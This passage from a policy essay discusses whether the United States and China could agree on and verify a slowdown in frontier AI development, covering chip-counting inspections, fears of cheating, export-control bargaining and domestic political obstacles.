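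Evaluators chosen by Anthropic might satisfy American regulators, but the Chinese government would have little reason to trust them. Chinese inspectors at Anthropic, or American inspectors at Moonshot, could learn secrets that would help their own country's developers. Argentina and Brazil let each other's nationals inspect their nuclear plants, but those inspections carry less of this risk because knowing how much uranium a plant holds does not help anyone build a better plant.

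Inspectors might avoid this problem by measuring how much computing power a company uses without seeing what it builds. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would limit the number of calculations used to train a model, track chips to check compliance, and restrict dangerous research.

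Counting chips could work because a small hidden site would need years to train a large model. If each chip can do 10¹⁵ calculations a second and a training run uses 40 per cent of that capacity, a data centre with 100,000 chips would take about 29 days to reach 10²⁶ calculations, the level at which Biden's order required companies to report a model. A hidden site with 1,000 chips would take almost eight years. But developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer calculations, so the limit would have to keep falling. Inspectors would also have to find chips that buyers had smuggled into China and would not want to declare.

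In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues are unsure whether slowing AI development would do more good than harm. They still want governments to fund verification technology now, because governments could not arrange a slowdown in time without it. They would slow only the riskiest research, and only after automated AI development had passed an agreed danger level. Their full report for the Institute for Progress recommends using the US–China dialogue to prepare for a possible slowdown.

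### Would China stop?

American critics object mainly to a pause by the United States alone, saying that China would carry on. Chinese officials and executives have given them good reason to think so by rejecting Amodei's proposal and putting development first. But Anthropic's conditions for a pause, quoted by the Council on Foreign Relations, are that leading laboratories in several countries stop together and can each verify that the others have stopped. According to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, this means that both the United States and China would have to take part.

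The objection does apply to Amodei's second step, which could slow American companies before China agreed to anything. If America's lead is eight months and Chinese developers keep their pace, a two-month slowdown would cut that lead by a quarter. The loss would be smaller if Chinese companies depended on American discoveries and slowed down too, but people who believe in a race to superintelligence may still consider it too large, however officials describe it.

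In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) expect Beijing to reject any slowdown that keeps it permanently in second place. They want Washington to threaten to slow China's progress unless Beijing accepts a deal that binds both countries. But NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* points out that Beijing could respond by restricting exports of rare earths, which American manufacturers need for missiles and drones, and that American data centres also use many Chinese components.

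A limit on AI capabilities that both countries were free to reach would be fairer to China, because American companies would stop at the limit while Chinese companies caught up. To accept it, the US government would have to value safety more than its lead, which even Amodei wants to be as large as possible. The shared risk might be a reason to accept the limit, but the United States would still lose its lead.

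### Cheating, chips and politics

Critics also expect China to cheat. They argue that an agreement would constrain the United States more than China, because American employees can talk to journalists or go to court, while a Chinese company might keep a secret project hidden for longer. Imperfect verification can answer this objection as long as it reveals a violation early enough for the other side to respond, which could mean within weeks if AI is improving itself. An American president could accept some risk of cheating in a slowdown, as Robert McNamara did with the nuclear test ban, but the agreement would still need inspections even if the two governments used friendlier language.

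Another fear is that Beijing will use safety talks to win relief from chip controls. Four people who attended the 2024 talks in Geneva told the Los Angeles Times, in *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), that the Chinese delegation had dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned to export controls. Jake Sullivan said in the same article that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a technology as a trap. The Foreign Affairs essay blames what happened in Geneva on the choice of delegates, since Washington sent technical experts while Beijing sent diplomats who dealt with chip controls.

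Both explanations may be right. But Beijing does not always insist on relief from the chip controls first. It agreed to the nuclear promise six months after Geneva, and to the incident channel in 2026, while the controls remained. The two governments can take small steps without discussing chips, but they could not agree to a slowdown that way, because inspectors would measure computing power. Washington might even offer to sell China more chips if it could track where they went, which would give Beijing a reason to accept inspections. But Washington would have to decide that safety was worth a stronger competitor.

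American politicians who favour talks also risk attack at home, as Bernie Sanders found when he appeared with two Chinese scientists. In May 2026, the analyst Aalok Mehta told the Los Angeles Times that almost no American policymakers supported formal talks with China on governing AI. Four months later the administration agreed to a regular dialogue, which suggests that support depends heavily on what the president wants. Yun Sun of the Stimson Center said in VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) that Congress could still create difficulties through hearings and investigations.

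Better language could help most with this political obstacle, because American politicians can defend talks without either country first giving up chips or admitting inspectors. Li suggests describing track-two work as a source of intelligence about Chinese thinking rather than a concession. That might protect a senator who meets Chinese scientists from criticism, but it also makes the meetings sound like a way to win the race. Chinese participants, who are supposed to be discussing a shared danger, would hear that description too.
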